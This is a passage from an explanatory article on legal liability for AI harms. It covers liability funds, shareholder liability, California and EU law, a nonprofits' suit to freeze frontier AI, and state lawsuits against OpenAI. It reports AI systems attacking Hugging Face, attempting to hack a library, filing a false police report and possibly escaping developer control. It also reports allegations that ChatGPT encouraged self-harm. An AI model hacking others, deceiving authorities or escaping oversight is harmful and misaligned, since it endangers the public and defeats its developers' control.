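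Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. AI developers would have a similar reason to watch one another if they shared a fund. Critics of the nuclear scheme, including the consumer group Public Citizen, call the liability cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for the worst accidents. A fund for AI would also be small compared with the danger. Five developers paying $20 billion each would cover only 1% of a $10 trillion loss.

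Limited liability normally protects shareholders from having to pay damages that their company can't. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders cover these unpaid damages in proportion to their holdings. Under their proposal, if a $100 billion firm caused a $10 trillion disaster, someone with $1,000 of its shares would owe $99,000.

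Many savers couldn't pay that, but the rule could work even if nobody collected the money. If the chance of owing the $99,000 were 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected cost would be $99 a year on a $1,000 investment. Buyers would pay much less for the shares, and the company could raise its value by making its models safer. Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, objected in 1992 that people beyond the reach of American courts would buy the shares and keep the price up. Until 1931, California had a similar rule that made shareholders liable for company debts in proportion to their holdings. Mark Weinstein later found no sign that share prices rose when the state dropped it.

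### The law now

Since January 2026, a Californian law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. If OpenAI were sued in California over the July attack, it couldn't use that defence. But AB 316 doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and OpenAI could still argue that its staff took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the flaw, or that the victim was partly at fault.

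The European Union goes further with its new product liability directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to hand over evidence, and they may presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

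A patient harmed by the clinic's chatbot could sue the developer under these rules. The developer might argue that the clinic set up the chatbot wrongly, and the court would then ask whether the mistake was foreseeable enough that a safe product should have guarded against it. Hugging Face could not sue under the directive over an attack like the one in July, because only individuals can claim and the research model was never on the market. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove.

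### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four American nonprofits want a court to act before a disaster. On 12 November 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins by listing what AI systems have already done: the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian breach, an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes the companies' leaders on the danger, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and comments that "Defendants are not wrong". It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophe might be uninsurable. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have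 no realistic plan to prevent such harm because they don't fully understand the systems they build.

One of these quotations is weaker evidence than it looks. The complaint quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime. A Hawaii resident who had also sued OpenAI used the same quotation in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, but conceded that Altman was probably joking.

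The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they say five practices are unlawful:

- Making AI systems that improve themselves.
- Developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.
- Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
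- Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
- Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. Their most encouraging precedent is probably a 2017 case in which a Californian appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. AI executives' statements about catastrophe could help to prove similar knowledge. But the paint companies had already harmed many homes, whereas most of the harm that worries the nonprofits has not happened yet.

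The plaintiffs want a court order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones. They don't ask for damages, which private plaintiffs can't recover under this law.

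The nonprofits first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, a private plaintiff in California has needed to show a loss of money or property caused by the unfair practice. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. That argument has a fair chance, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue on similar grounds. The court required the association to have spent the money on protecting its existing mission, not on preparing the lawsuit.

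The order itself may be harder to win. A judge would need a way to tell whether a new model is more capable than an old one, which is hard when a model can be better at biology but worse at programming. The order would also block a model that was both more capable and safer. Foreign developers could carry on, since none of them is a defendant. The companies are also likely to argue that the decision belongs to lawmakers, who required safety plans and incident reports in SB 53 but did not ban development. The plaintiffs could reply that publishing a safety plan doesn't entitle a company to endanger the public.

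Meta declined to comment, and the other defendants did not immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Some of them may face conflicting demands. Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down.

### Florida and eight other states

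State attorneys general don't have to show that they lost money, and they can ask for penalties. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, while OpenAI advertised it as safe. The claims include deception, negligence, strict liability for a defective product and public nuisance. The state argues that ChatGPT's dangers, including human extinction, outweigh its benefits, and says the defendants themselves acknowledge that extinction is possible.

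Florida also wants to make Altman personally liable. It alleges that he pushed out a version of ChatGPT without enough safety review, ignoring precautions that OpenAI's scientists had urged. If the claim succeeded, the company's limited liability would not protect him. The state seeks punitive damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It says that millions of Floridians use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the maximum for those violations would be $10 billion. Separately, Florida's prosecutors have opened a criminal investigation after reading the conversations between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University in April 2025.

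On 28 September Florida asked the judge to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state's lawyers called it a rare request that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed", because Altman had supported slowing down. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had already paused training its most capable models and would not resume without more safeguards. Florida's request can't have caused the pause, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. The pause gives a judge less reason to intervene urgently, but Florida wants a limit that the company can't lift by itself.

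Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October. They accuse it of misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust in ways that can reinforce delusions or encourage self-harm. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show this, so such an order could in effect ban self-improving models.

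OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). The company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may date from before then. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. On rogue agents, OpenAI said its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July attack.

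### What courts have decided

Courts have settled very little so far. By 13 November, nobody had reported a ruling in the nonprofits' day-old case, Florida's request for an order was still pending, and no court had found the eight states' allegations to be true.

Lawsuits over the Florida State shooting may produce an important ruling sooner. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product and that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them, according to a 25 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If courts accept that a chatbot isn't a product, American users will lose the strict liability claim that European users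 have just gained.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

Many of the new cases could also end in settlements. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children on Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. Its safety promises didn't bind other companies, and Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI could agree to outside checks long before any verdict, and it would then have a strong commercial reason to want the same checks for its rivals.
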